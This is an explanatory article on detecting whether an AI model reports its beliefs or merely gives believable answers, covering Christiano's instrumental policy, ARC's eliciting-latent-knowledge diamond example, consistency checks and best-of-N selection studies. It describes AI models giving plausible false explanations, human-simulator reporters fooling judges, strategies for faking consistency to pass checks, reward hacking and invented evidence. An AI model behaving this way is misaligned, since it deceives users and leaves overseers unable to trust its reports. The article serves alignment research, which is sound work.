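# Telling an honest AI model from one that only sounds believable when its answers cannot be checked

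## Two kinds of answerer that can give the same answers

Some questions put to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are unverifiable, meaning that the people judging the answers cannot check them at the time, though a true answer may exist. Examples are whether two companies will merge next month, whether a long program hides a subtle fault, and why the model itself picked one option over another. A model will usually still answer fluently, and its answers will often agree with one another. It may be reporting what it believes, or it may have learned in training to say what people find believable. Telling these apart is a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. It matters in practice because an honest model could tell people things they have no other way of finding out.

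### The trading assistant

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an AI that learns to make money for its owner and, at the same time, to answer the owner's questions about the world. The owner might ask why Alice has just wired $1,000 into the account, or what Bob is thinking. Suppose the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger announcement, having inferred that the companies' executives have spent the past month in talks. Christiano wanted the AI to tell the owner about both the expected merger and the talks when asked.

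Christiano called the obvious approach the naive training strategy. It is to choose questions that people can answer reliably and train the AI to reproduce their answers. At least two policies (learned ways of answering) do well at this. One puts what the AI believes into words. Christiano called it the intended policy, but "honest policy" is plainer, provided that it covers the AI's uncertainty as well as its conclusions. The other works out what the judges would say, or accept, and gives that answer. He called it the instrumental policy because it gives good answers only as a means to a good training score. "Credibility-optimised policy" describes it better.

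The honest policy and the credibility-optimised policy behave identically on the training questions. If the owner asks for yesterday's closing price, both give the right figure, the honest policy because the AI believes it and the credibility-optimised policy because the owner will look it up. Both answers get the same score, so the scores can't be used to select one policy over the other during training.

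The two policies give different answers to questions that the judges would get wrong or cannot settle. Asked whether anything is about to happen at the company, the honest policy mentions the merger. An owner who has seen no sign of a merger might find that far-fetched, in which case the credibility-optimised policy answers that nothing much is going on and the shares simply looked cheap. Under both policies, the AI knows about the merger and trades on it. Having people rate answers instead of writing them does not remove the difficulty, because a policy can aim for high ratings just as well as it can imitate written answers.

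Many of the optimists Christiano had talked to expected smart enough models to learn the honest policy, and "answer as well as you can" does look like a natural thing to learn. He gave two reasons for doubt. People make predictable mistakes, and a policy that reproduces those mistakes scores better than one that corrects them. Later experiments did find that human feedback rewards convincing errors. Also, an AI that must predict people to do its job already has most of what it needs for the second policy, whereas the honest policy also needs a way to translate the AI's picture of the world into ordinary language. Neither reason shows how often training goes wrong, and Christiano proposed experiments to find out, for instance with questions about French sentences.

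*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about when training can produce an AI that simulates its judge. In the paper's model, the judge rewards an answer when it matches the judge's own best guess. An AI is "robustly capable" if it earns the best achievable score under any change of circumstances. If the judge makes mistakes during training, and the AI can learn the pattern of those mistakes, then every robustly capable AI ends up simulating the judge. If the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an AI that simulates the judge.

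The second theorem, which gives the paper its title, is much weaker than the title suggests. It assumes a training method that doesn't favour any AI with a perfect score over another, whereas real methods have biases that may or may not favour honesty. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty without quantifying the risk.

This problem is better known as "eliciting latent knowledge", after *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC). In the report, an AI predicts what a set of cameras will show. Some plans tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is really going on. The AI's prediction model contains the fact of the tampering, but it is difficult to extract.

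### Honest, truthful, plausible, consistent

In *Truthful and honest AI*, Owain Evans calls a system honest if it asserts only what it believes, and truthful to the degree that it avoids false statements. A system that believes the Earth is flat is honest but not truthful if it says so, and truthful but not honest if it says the Earth is round to do better on science quizzes. In the second case, the system is a small example of a credibility-optimised policy, and a teacher would mark its answer correct.

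Friedl and colleagues make the same distinction using two models of the world, the true one and the AI's own. For a question about some quantity Y, the answer y is truthful if Y = y in the true model. It is honest if, given what the AI has observed, no other value is more probable in the AI's own model: Pr(Y = y) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ) for every alternative ŷ. They also show that the two properties coincide for a capable enough AI with enough information, since its best guesses are then always right. Under this definition, an AI that gives the merger a 55% chance could say flatly that it will happen and still be honest, because that is its best guess. Most owners would reasonably call that answer misleading, so an honest policy in the fuller sense must also report the 55%.

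An answer is plausible if it looks like a good answer to a judge who cannot check it. Suppose an AI buys shares because of merger news but says, "The shares looked cheap against earnings." Its answer is plausible but not honest. Answers are consistent if they could all be true together. A consistency check compares several answers and fails the model if they could not all be true. If the AI repeats its false explanation ten times with the same figures, its answers are consistent but still not truthful. An honest answer can also fail either test. The AI's real reason, the merger news, may sound implausible, and an honest model with muddled beliefs will report the muddle and fail the consistency check.

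Developers use "truthful" and "honest" differently, so their documents are easy to misread when compared. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, as quoted in *Model Integrity and Character*, defines "truthful" as sincerely asserting only what the model believes to be true, which is honesty in Evans's terms. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, as paraphrased in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), treats honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

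### Why the judge cannot check

Some answers, such as the one about the merger or any forecast, can be checked later. Friedl and colleagues give the older example of Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Nobody could confirm it by looking until September 1846, when Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope about one degree from the predicted place. A judge who keeps records can score old forecasts and learn something about the forecaster, but this is little help to an owner who has to decide before the announcement.

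Other answers are too hard for the particular judge to check. Friedl and colleagues imagine an AI that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels, all of which are correct. It then meets code with faults too subtle for the engineer to spot. Labelling code correctly and labelling it as the engineer would gave the same results during training, but they give different results on this code. Researchers can stage this situation in a laboratory because they can know the ground truth (the correct label) and withhold it from the judge. What Bob is thinking is an extreme case, because there is a fact of the matter but even asking Bob may not reveal it.

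Other questions are about the model's own internal states. A later event can settle "Is a merger coming?", but none will settle "Why did you buy?", because the answer depends on what happened inside the AI. *Introduction to inaccessible information* applies Christiano's argument to such explanations: if whoever gives the reward can't tell the true explanation from a merely convincing one, the model may learn to give the most convincing one.

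In a special case, researchers at Anthropic could know the real reason for a model's answer because they had planted it. They showed models example questions in which a marker always appeared on the correct answer, then moved the marker to a wrong one. When a model follows the marker but justifies its choice with subject-matter reasons that never mention it, the justification is plausible but false. Outside such experiments, nobody can check the stated reason against the real one, and it is not obvious that the model can either.

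### Lies, indifference and honest mistakes

A policy that was not optimised for credibility can still give false answers. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) divides failures of truthfulness into capability failures, where the model expresses a mistaken belief, and dishonesty, where it does not convey the belief it has. The grading instructions in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) likewise warn that disagreement with the reference answer does not prove deception, since the model may be mistaken or confused. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which ran seven models on 720 software-development tasks, has a separate label for hallucinations and capability failures. Its graders call a response deceptive only after looking in the model's written reasoning for evidence that it recognised the task as infeasible. This method works only where the reasoning is available and means what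 it appears to mean.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying strictly, as making a statement that differs from the model's belief with the intent that someone accept it as true. They ask a model about a fact while pressuring it to misstate that fact, ask again neutrally, and count a lie if the two answers conflict. Across 27 models, more training compute correlated with more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The models are now old, but the result is still a good reason not to treat a model's knowledge as evidence of its honesty.

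Ren and colleagues take the model's stable answer to neutral questions as its belief. This is sensible for something like the US poverty rate in 2020, but it fails when the answer can't be checked, as with the trading assistant. A credibility-optimised AI also tells a neutral questioner that the shares are cheap, so the method records that claim as its belief and counts the AI as honest.

A credibility-optimised policy may contradict a belief it holds, as the trading assistant does, or it may produce something that sounds right regardless of whether it is true. This indifference to the truth falls between a lie and a mistake. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses "behavioral deception" for misleading output that arises from training dynamics or statistical regularities and serves no goal. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* argues that much current misbehaviour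 looks like this, because models oversell their work and claim too early to have finished, but do not seem to have a coherent deceptive disposition. It also reports that training mid-sized models on plausible but false reasoning usually had almost the same downstream effects as training them on true reasoning.

A lie and an indifferent bluff look the same to a reader. The difference matters to anyone building a lie detector, a method for classifying statements by whether the model believes them, because an indifferent model may have no contrary belief to detect.

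### When passing a test means something

A test tells the two policies apart only if they pass it at different rates. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which an honest model passes divided by the rate at which a credibility-optimised one does. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the odds that a model is honest before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it passes.

Suppose an investigator starts at even odds that a model is honest. An honest model passes a certain consistency check 95% of the time, and a bluffer that has had no exposure to this kind of check passes 20% of the time. The ratio of these pass rates is 95/20, or 4.75, so a pass moves the odds of honesty from 1:1 to 4.75:1 and the probability from 50% to about 83%. If the bluffer is then trained against the check until it passes 94% of the time, while the honest model still passes 95% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.01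 and a pass leaves the probability at about 50%.

Repeating the check would help little. It would take about 147 passes to give as much evidence against the trained bluffer as that one pass gives against the unprepared one, and only if the passes were independent, which passes of the same check by the same model are not. A failure is also weak evidence when the only alternative to honesty is the trained bluffer. It would lower the probability of honesty only to 45%, compared with about 6% if the only alternative were the unprepared one.

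The investigator usually does not know which sort of bluffer to worry about. If the honest model, the unprepared bluffer and the trained bluffer each start with a one-third chance, then after a pass the honest model and the trained bluffer each have about a 45% chance, and the unprepared bluffer about 10%. The pass makes honesty somewhat more likely, but it equally raises the chance of a trained bluffer, the most troublesome possibility. So the pass rate of honest models is not much use alone. The investigator also needs the pass rate of a model known to be bluffing, preferably one that has had practice.

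A ratio of 1 can occur in real measurements. *RAILS* (2026), which proposes a protocol for approving work in commerce between AI agents, includes a trial with 30 matched pairs of cases. In each pair, an agent reported on its own work in identical words, but the work was sound in one case and defective in the other. None of the AI judges approved the sound work more often than the defective work, and several approved the defective work slightly more often.

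## The theoretical argument over whether consistency checks leave only the truth

A bluffer trained against one consistency check can pass it about as often as an honest model, but it may still fail the next one. Every new check rules out some false answers, so with enough checks the truth might become easier to learn than a false story that stays consistent under any questioning. Christiano proposed a version of this hope in 2021. The argument over it began with a thought experiment about French and moved to calculations about a stolen diamond, and neither side has a proof.

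### Judges who know no French

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Christiano imagined a language model like GPT-3 that has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. Its judges speak only English and want to ask it about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar in a textbook and about word meanings in a dictionary, but they can't check its answers about tone, such as whether a writer sounds angry or sad. The model must have learned something about tone, because tone helps predict the next word, but its answers may not reflect what it has learned.

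Christiano guessed that accurate training on grammar and definitions would not be enough to make the model accurate on tone. He thought the chances were a lot better if the judges also trained it on tone, to a lower standard. People who know no French still know what an answer about tone should look like. If they ask whether the writer is angry or sad, they can see that "'en colère' means 'angry'" doesn't answer the question, while "the word 'fin' suggests sadness more than anger" does, though it may be wrong. The judges can also compare the claimed tone with the literal meaning of the sentence, or ask about the same construction in several contexts and mark the model down when its answers conflict.

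This extra training rules out models that give nonsensical answers about tone. Any model that remains is, in Christiano's words, "either telling the truth or bullshitting very convincingly". The same training forces the model to be accurate about grammar and definitions, so telling the truth about everything might be the simplest thing for it to learn.

Bilingual speakers could make this a real experiment by giving correct answers only about grammar and definitions during training, then grading the model's answers about tone. Christiano wanted only three to five categories of question, far fewer than machine learning normally uses, because he thought the real problem offers few. People can answer some questions quickly and others with careful thought. On harder questions, even careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis would catch, and on the hardest they never get the right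 answer. A model would have to stay honest on the hardest questions after training on only the other three categories.

He also saw that success with French might be weak evidence, because the model starts out with a bias towards honesty there. Honest answers about French sentences resemble text in its original training data, and convincing bluffs do not. It would have no such bias on a subject that no human understands. He thought a better test would use a model that plays StarCraft and has to explain the game without having been trained on any text about it. Even for French, he put the chance of a strong positive result at only about 50%. Researchers have since run similar experiments, but the dispute in 2021 was over what to expect from them.

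### Isolated points or a continuous range

In the comments under the post, one critic put the chance of a negative result above 80%. Christiano was less pessimistic, and to explain why, he pictured every possible way of answering questions as a point in a space with an enormous number of dimensions. Training for honesty means hitting one particular point. Each plausibility check removes the points that fail it. If the checks are strict enough, perhaps only isolated points are left, and honesty may be the one that training reaches most easily. He added that this picture, taken literally, was probably too optimistic.

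The critic argued that the checks remove some of the dimensions but leave a continuous range of policies rather than isolated points. Models anywhere in that range would pass, from completely honest to "coherent-but-often-inaccurate". If so, the checks do not push a model towards honesty.

Christiano asked what a coherent but often inaccurate model would be like. He argued that staying coherent takes a lot of work, because the model has to understand what people mean by "tone" and how it bears on everything else they might ask about. Once a model can do that, telling the truth may take no extra work.

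Such a model is easy to imagine for French, though. Formal French letters often close with "Je vous prie d'agréer, Madame, l'expression de mes sentiments distingués", which conveys about as much feeling as "Yours faithfully". Suppose a model reads the phrase as a sign of warmth. A judge with a dictionary will find that the literal meaning, roughly "please accept the expression of my distinguished sentiments", supports this reading, perhaps better than it supports the correct one. The model gives the same reading for the same reason in every letter, so asking again doesn't expose the mistake. Another model could make this mistake and a similar one about some other formula, and a third could make ten such mistakes. These models would form a coherent series with rising error rates, as the critic said.

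A more persistent judge might notice that the same phrase closes letters threatening legal action, and ask why the writers would feel warmly towards people they are about to sue. Christiano's claim was about the limit of this process, where the model looks coherent however people investigate it, including by methods not used in its training. He thought honesty became much more plausible at that point. The critic compared this to the hope that training a model on ever more hostile inputs will eventually remove all its failures, and was pessimistic about both.

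They also disagreed about the existing evidence. The critic thought researchers had in effect already tried training for plausibility alone, for instance when careless raters graded summaries, and had got plausible but incorrect output. The critic gave such training less than a 1% chance of working by itself. Christiano replied that careless raters are also careless about coherence, and that nobody had asked a model several questions about one text and checked that the answers agreed. His reply was fair, but it shows only that the earlier failures were not conclusive.

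Comparing the uncheckable answers only with one another cannot be enough. A model that swapped "angry" and "sad" throughout would pass every such comparison, because its answers would fit together as well as the true ones. To catch the swap, the judges need to check some answers against something they know independently, such as the dictionary meaning of "colère" (French for "anger"). So a large number of checks is not much use if few of them draw on independent knowledge.

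Another commenter doubted that the experiment would give a clear verdict. In one hypothetical case, a model trained on correct answers about tone and a model trained only for coherence both give incoherent answers 10% of the time, but the first gives coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time and the second 17%. Christiano said he would tentatively count that as a negative result. But a model trained on correct answers also learns new facts about tone, so some of the seven-point gap might come from the second model's ignorance rather than dishonesty.

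### When consistency does carry truth across

A consistency check guarantees a true answer in one case. Christiano raised it by comparing his proposal with amplification, a method in which an AI answers a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. Suppose the judges know a rule f that determines the hard answer B from the easier answers A, so that B = f(A). If A is correct and the pair passes the check, then B is also correct.

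If the judges already know that the first and third of three letters are angry and the second is not, then only one answer to "How many of the letters are angry?" can pass. The critic accepted the argument but said that the condition rarely holds, because the answers people already have are usually consistent with several answers to a new question. An example from Friedl and colleagues illustrates this. The developers of a weather reporter have measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine. "It was sunny" fits poorly with a day of steady rain. On a dry, mild day, both "sunny" and "overcast" fit the measurements, so checking against them cannot show which is true.

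The condition also implies that the judges could have worked out B themselves, so the question was laborious for them but not strictly unverifiable. An owner can check the trading assistant's weekly profit against the record of its trades, which determines the figure, but no set of past trades determines whether a merger is coming. The guarantee is still useful for long chains of reasoning that nobody has time to follow in full, if the judges can trust the answers that the reasoning rests on.

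If they cannot, training that penalizes a model when A and B clash may lead it to change a true A to fit a false B. Amplification avoids this because it only changes B to fit A. Christiano acknowledged the difference but wasn't sure how much it mattered.

### The diamond in the vault

ARC's December 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, puts the problem in a form that allows calculation. In its example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show if a given plan is carried out. The AI then searches for plans whose forecast footage looks good to people. A plan that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal looks as good to them as one that stops the thief.

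The predictor must represent the swap somewhere in its calculations, or it could not forecast the footage correctly. So the developers add a reporter, a component that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

ARC describes two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at every position in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The human simulator uses only the plan and the forecast footage, the same evidence a person would have, to work out what a person watching would conclude, and gives that as its answer. The direct translator corresponds to the honest policy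 and the human simulator to the credibility-optimised policy, although the human simulator need not be trying to please anyone.

ARC used a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" looks for any imaginable case in which that training would produce the human simulator. One such case defeats the proposal, however unlikely. When ARC concludes that a method fails, it means that the method is not guaranteed to work, though it might still work on most real systems.

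Preferring simpler or faster reporters does not guarantee an honest one. A person's model of the world has a fixed size, but the predictor's could grow with no obvious limit, and translating it could eventually take more rules and more computing than imitating the person. ARC hoped that consistency checks would increase the rules and computing that imitation needs. A reporter that simulates a human works out each answer separately, without checking it against the others. Given two nearly identical plans, one with visible tampering and one with hidden tampering, it reports tampering only in the first, and a judge who compares the two answers may become suspicious.

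Sam Marks proposed a check of this kind, which won one of the prizes that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered for ideas early in 2022. ARC's *ELK prize results* illustrate it with a robber who puts up a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the untouched room. The screen goes up in one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up too fast for the camera to catch. The human simulator reports the diamond missing nine times and then suddenly reports it safe, while the direct translator's answers hardly change. However, it is hard to define a small change in the world. If the predictor stores its picture as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" is a small change to the list but may be a very large one in the vault, in which case an honest translator would look erratic.

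### Two events that never happen together

ARC's most detailed example involves a statistical trace of imitation. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops the robbery. Over some set of plans, the vault stops it 1% of the time, and 1% of the time something tampers with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe in about 2% of cases.

Some of the plans have a feature X, such as reading one location in the computer's memory over and over. People can see X but don't think it matters, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1%. The predictor has learned that X helps corrupt the camera, so it puts the chance of tampering at 49%. Given X, the predictor therefore predicts that the diamond will look safe about 50% of the time, while a person would expect 2%.

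The human simulator starts from the predictor's forecast, so in half of the cases with X it has footage of a diamond that looks safe. It then reasons like a person who knows of two explanations, tampering and a successful defence, and considers them equally likely. The simulator therefore reports tampering in 50% × 50% = 25% of cases with X and a safe diamond in another 25%. It almost never reports both, since either is enough to explain the footage. The direct translator reads both facts from the predictor, which treats them as independent, rather than inferring them from the footage.

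| Given X | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Reports tampering | 25% | 49% |
| Reports the diamond safe | 25% | 1% |
| Reports both | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 6.25% | 0.49% |

In 1,000 cases with X, the simulator reports both events about five times, whereas independent events with its own reported frequencies would coincide about 62 times. The translator also reports both about five times, almost exactly as expected. (The simulator's 0.5% is ARC's figure. Applying ARC's own formula strictly gives about 0.25%, which makes the mismatch larger.)

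The judge can detect the simulator from the pattern in its answers, even if every answer is believable and the judge doesn't know what happened in any of the 1,000 cases. The pattern arises because tampering and a successful defence are competing explanations of the footage, although in the vault itself one need not make the other less likely.

They might compete there too, for instance if the vault has the resources for only one of them. ARC answers that the simulator will still show a stronger negative correlation than the translator whenever people underestimate how often the diamond will look safe given X. When people overestimate it, the simulator's correlation is too positive. So the check has to compare the human and predicted figures, here 2% and 50%, and penalise a correlation in the direction that imitation would produce.

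### Faking the correlation

A reporter trained against this check would have to play what ARC calls the "look consistent game". It could start with the human simulator's answers and search for a feature X of the current plan that would make two of those answers suspiciously correlated. It would then shift the answers in the opposite direction while keeping the forecast footage the same, and repeat this for other features until it had removed enough suspicious patterns.

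To do this, it has to identify where people's expectations are wrong, and in which direction. The obvious way is to run the predictor on many plans that share the feature. For a very large predictor, that takes a lot of computation, and honest translation may well take less.

ARC gets around this with a model of intermediate size. Suppose the human picture of the world has size N and the predictor's has size 10¹² × N. A model of size 2N might be just good enough to detect the main human errors, such as overlooking the importance of X. If the compute needed to run a model is proportional to its size, a million runs of the 2N model take 500,000 times less compute than a single run of the predictor. The cheating reporter could then need much less compute than the translator.

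In the online discussion of the report, a reader objected that a model of size 2N would miss nearly everything that separates a person from a predictor a trillion times larger. It may account for the memory trick, but the fake will fail the check on other plans, which will use tricks the model doesn't account for. The reply was that the most suspicious correlations probably come from the largest human errors, which a slightly better model is likely to catch. Large enough savings in computing can also outweigh a few failures. This is a plausible guess about how errors are distributed in models that nobody has built.

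The fake might even pass the check more often than the translator, because it can adjust its answers to whatever the check rewards. The translator reports the world as the predictor represents it, even where that clashes with people's mistaken expectations. If the fake did pass more often, the likelihood ratio would be below 1. ARC said it had very little idea whether this would be fatal to the approach.

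ARC also had a more general reason to suspect that some cheating strategy always exists. If none did, consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth, but people usually need something more to choose between consistent stories, such as a preference for simple theories that have worked before. The cheat would also have to take less computation than honest translation, and ARC called its argument for this "very far from watertight". It had only a rough sketch of the cheat and had not checked that it would work against a fully specified test. It thought it "quite possible" that some check would give honest translation a large computational advantage. Even a smaller advantage could help, because if translation became a useful shortcut, the best reporter would contain a translator that developers might be able to extract.

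### Later proposals and a formal limit

ARC received 197 entries in its prize competition and published the counterexamples it had found to the main families of proposals. One proposal, from Abram Demski, would make the reporter answer questions about altered situations. The developers change the predictor's internal state as little as possible until the reporter gives a different answer to one question, such as that the diamond is gone. They then rerun the rest of the prediction and ask a person whether the reporter's other answers make sense. This looks hard for a human simulator to fake, since it has no obvious place for such a change.

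The Alignment Research Center imagined a reporter that monitors one fixed part of the predictor's state. While that part looks normal, the reporter imitates a person. If someone alters that part, the reporter treats the change as a coded description of an imagined situation and answers as a person reasoning about that situation would. Because the coded change is smaller than any realistic one, the developers' procedure selects it, and the resulting answers pass every consistency test.

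In ARC's analysis, training several reporters and requiring them to agree does no better. It can help only if some of the reporters are already honest. If training tends to produce a particular kind of human simulator, most of the reporters will be of that kind, and requiring agreement will favour them further.

Other entrants suggested training on a series of increasingly careful judges and hoping that the model would extrapolate to the truth. ARC objected that the model might just learn to imitate a somewhat better judge than any in its training. Labelling each answer with the judge's quality would not remove the problem, because a model can learn how the data for each label was produced and still behave badly when given a label it never saw in training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, training them under oversight of varying quality to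 draw out what they know about an ideal evaluator. It still describes the problem in terms of the direct translator and the human simulator. ARC's objection applies to it to the extent that the ideal evaluator lies outside the range seen in training, although an objection of this type can't show how often real models would go wrong.

The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues covers consistency checks too, because a penalty for inconsistent answers is just more feedback on behaviour. But the theorem applies only to training that doesn't favour one AI over another that is equally capable. ARC's proposal relies on favouring the one that uses less computation, which ARC hopes will be the honest reporter, so it combines the consistency check with a penalty on computation. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the proposal, but whether the honest reporter does use less computation remains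 open.

### Why the answers agree

In 2021, ARC was most excited about looking inside the system to find out why a reporter's answers are consistent. Suppose people expect that a diamond in the room at ten minutes will usually still be there at eleven. The direct translator's answers meet this expectation because the predictor has a structure that makes it true. In the simplest case, one artificial neuron represents the diamond being there at ten minutes, another represents it being there at eleven, and a strong connection links the two. The human simulator's answers meet it too, but largely because the simulator searches for a story that a person would find consistent.

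Developers might be able to use this difference in training. They could favour reporters whose consistency has a simple explanation, or one that depends on the predictor more than on the reporter. ARC also suggested a version that amounts to a likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the observed reason for consistency is if the reporter correctly matches the parts of the predictor's picture to the parts of the human one with how probable it is for a random reporter. If the odds start at a million to one against correct matching, and the reason is ten million times more probable under correct matching, the odds become ten to one in favour. The human simulator would gain little from this test, because a reporter that searches for consistent stories will produce them whether or not it matches the parts correctly.

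The Alignment Research Center (ARC) admitted that it could not say precisely what a reason is. It later released a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, roughly the practice of treating quantities as unrelated until there is some reason to think otherwise. ARC described formalising it as an open problem central to its approach. Developers cannot apply the test to a real model until somebody solves that problem or finds another way to define a reason.

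An objection from mathematical logic concerns what makes a translation honest. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. A reporter could likewise search for an interpretation of the predictor's internal state that makes the teacher's answers true. It could use a dictionary in which "diamond" refers to whatever part of the predictor fits those answers, and it would not have to misreport anything.

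Some of these false dictionaries are easy to eliminate. Suppose the predictor contains a billion independent on-off quantities, each on half the time, and the teacher has said in 20 cases whether the diamond is in the room. About 950 of the quantities will match all 20 answers by chance. After 40 cases, the chance that even one still matches them all is about one in a thousand. But a quantity that stands for "a person would think the diamond is there" matches every answer the teacher will give, so more answers of the same kind cannot eliminate it.

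One suggested remedy is to train the reporter on the work of interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, so that it learns to respect the predictor's structure. It might also help to follow each of the predictor's concepts from when it first forms in training, while the network is still simple enough to understand. ARC thought this would run into the same difficulty in the hardest cases. Where a familiar concept corresponds to something very complicated inside the network, researchers too could invent the structure they were looking for, and they would probably have to choose between rival interpretations partly by checking which were consistent.

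## How the number of possible answers helps and hinders detection

A question's answer space is the set of answers it allows. A larger answer space gives judges more to check, but it also gives a credibility-optimised policy more answers to choose from. When the trading assistant's owner asks whether anything is about to happen at the company, the answer space has two members, and the owner has nothing to compare a "no" with. If the assistant writes a page about the company instead, the answer space is astronomically large, and the owner can compare each claim on the page with all the others.

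### How the comparisons add up

Ten claims make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs to compare. If a bluffing model passes each comparison 90% of the time and the comparisons are independent, it passes all 45 with probability 0.9⁴⁵, or about 0.9%. Five claims make only ten pairs, and the same model would pass all of those about 35% of the time. An honest model that fails 1% of comparisons would pass all 45 about 64% of the time. A perfect score on all 45 is therefore about 73 times as likely from the honest model as from the bluffing one, while a pass on a single comparison is only 1.1 times as likely.

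Judges can also compare more than two claims at once. Any two of "Alice is taller than Bob", "Bob is taller than Carol" and "Carol is taller than Alice" could be true together, but all three could not. Ten claims form 1,013 groups of two or more.

Independence here means that passing one comparison makes the bluffer no more likely to pass the next. This is roughly true of a bluffer that makes up each claim separately. A better bluffer bases every claim on a single false story. The trading assistant could start from "the shares looked cheap" and add that the price had lagged behind its rivals', that earnings were steady and that there was no unusual news. The 45 comparisons then pass or fail together. If 90% of its stories are consistent, the bluffer gets a perfect score 90% of the time. The honest model gets one less often because it occasionally slips, so a perfect score becomes slight evidence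 against honesty.

The Alignment Research Center described a bluffer like this in its 2022 prize results. Some entrants had proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers vary with what is happening in the vault, since a human simulator gives the same answers whenever the footage is the same. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick one possible world that fits the footage, then answers every question as if that world were the real one. Its answers vary and agree with one another, but they don't reliably reflect what happened to the diamond. As with the French sentences, the judge needs some independent knowledge to catch it.

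### Searching for a convincing falsehood

Suppose only 1% of the false answers to a question look convincing. A bluffer that submits its first attempt will almost always fail. If it draws 500 independent attempts and submits the best-looking one, it has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, chance of finding at least one that looks convincing. With 69 attempts, the chance is already about 50%. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so the bluffer can't search for a more convincing one.

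Developers use this kind of selection to improve answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes one method, best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. A reward model is typically a second model that has learned to predict people's ratings. Training against a reward model also searches for high-scoring responses, but over many more samples.

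The calculation assumes that all 500 attempts are false. If half of them are true, and 20% of the true ones look convincing, there will be about 50 convincing true answers and only two or three convincing false ones, so selection will mostly pick true answers. The danger is greatest when the model offers no true answers, or when the most convincing false answer looks better than any true one.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines excessive selection as selection past the threshold where true quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. The threshold can be low. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 result in which 25% of the preference labels were noisy, about the rate at which real raters disagree, and selection made performance worse once N exceeded 16. Combining several reward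 models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, according to work cited in *From Curiosity to Caution*. These results concern general answer quality, so they are only indirect evidence about truth.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) provide more direct evidence about explanations in *Truthful or Fabricated?*. They gave a small open model algebra problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, but told it not to use them. Accuracy rose from 75.2% with one response to 93.6% when a reward model chose the best of 16, while the share of explanations that admitted using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The reward model received only the text, and it scored correct answers lower when they admitted breaking the rule.

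But selection did not make the model rely more on the book. The right solution's advantage over an unrelated one shrank slightly as N grew, from 18.8 percentage points to 15.0, so much of the gain in accuracy was legitimate. The result was worse in a second task, where the researchers told the model to avoid stereotypes while choosing a pronoun for someone with a stated profession. The profession's effect on the rate of stereotyped answers grew from 7.6 points to 20.9, while admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

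In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much models changed the political opinions of nearly 77,000 UK adults. One method sampled at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a reward model predicted would be most persuasive. This increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 percentage points with open models but by only 0.6 with commercial ones. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies varied less, leaving the reward model less to choose from, which would fit the search argument.

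Across the experiments, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so longer answers did not make people more wary. One version of GPT-4o, when told to use information, made more than 25 such claims per conversation. That gives at least 300 pairs of claims, which hardly anyone would compare without help. This is one reason researchers have tried training models to write answers that are easy to check.

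Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and rewarded them almost entirely for raising a juror model's stated probability of conviction. When the juror started at 10%, the prosecutors invented about one piece of evidence per game before training and more than six after 100 steps. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, so an auditor can count the claims that have no basis in it. In open-ended text, an invented fact may look just like a true one that the judge has never heard of.

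The juror and the auditor were the same model, so the inventions helped persuade a model that could pick them out when told to look for them. The prosecutors got worse at recognising inventions as they trained, so some of this behaviour looks like indifference to the truth rather than lying.

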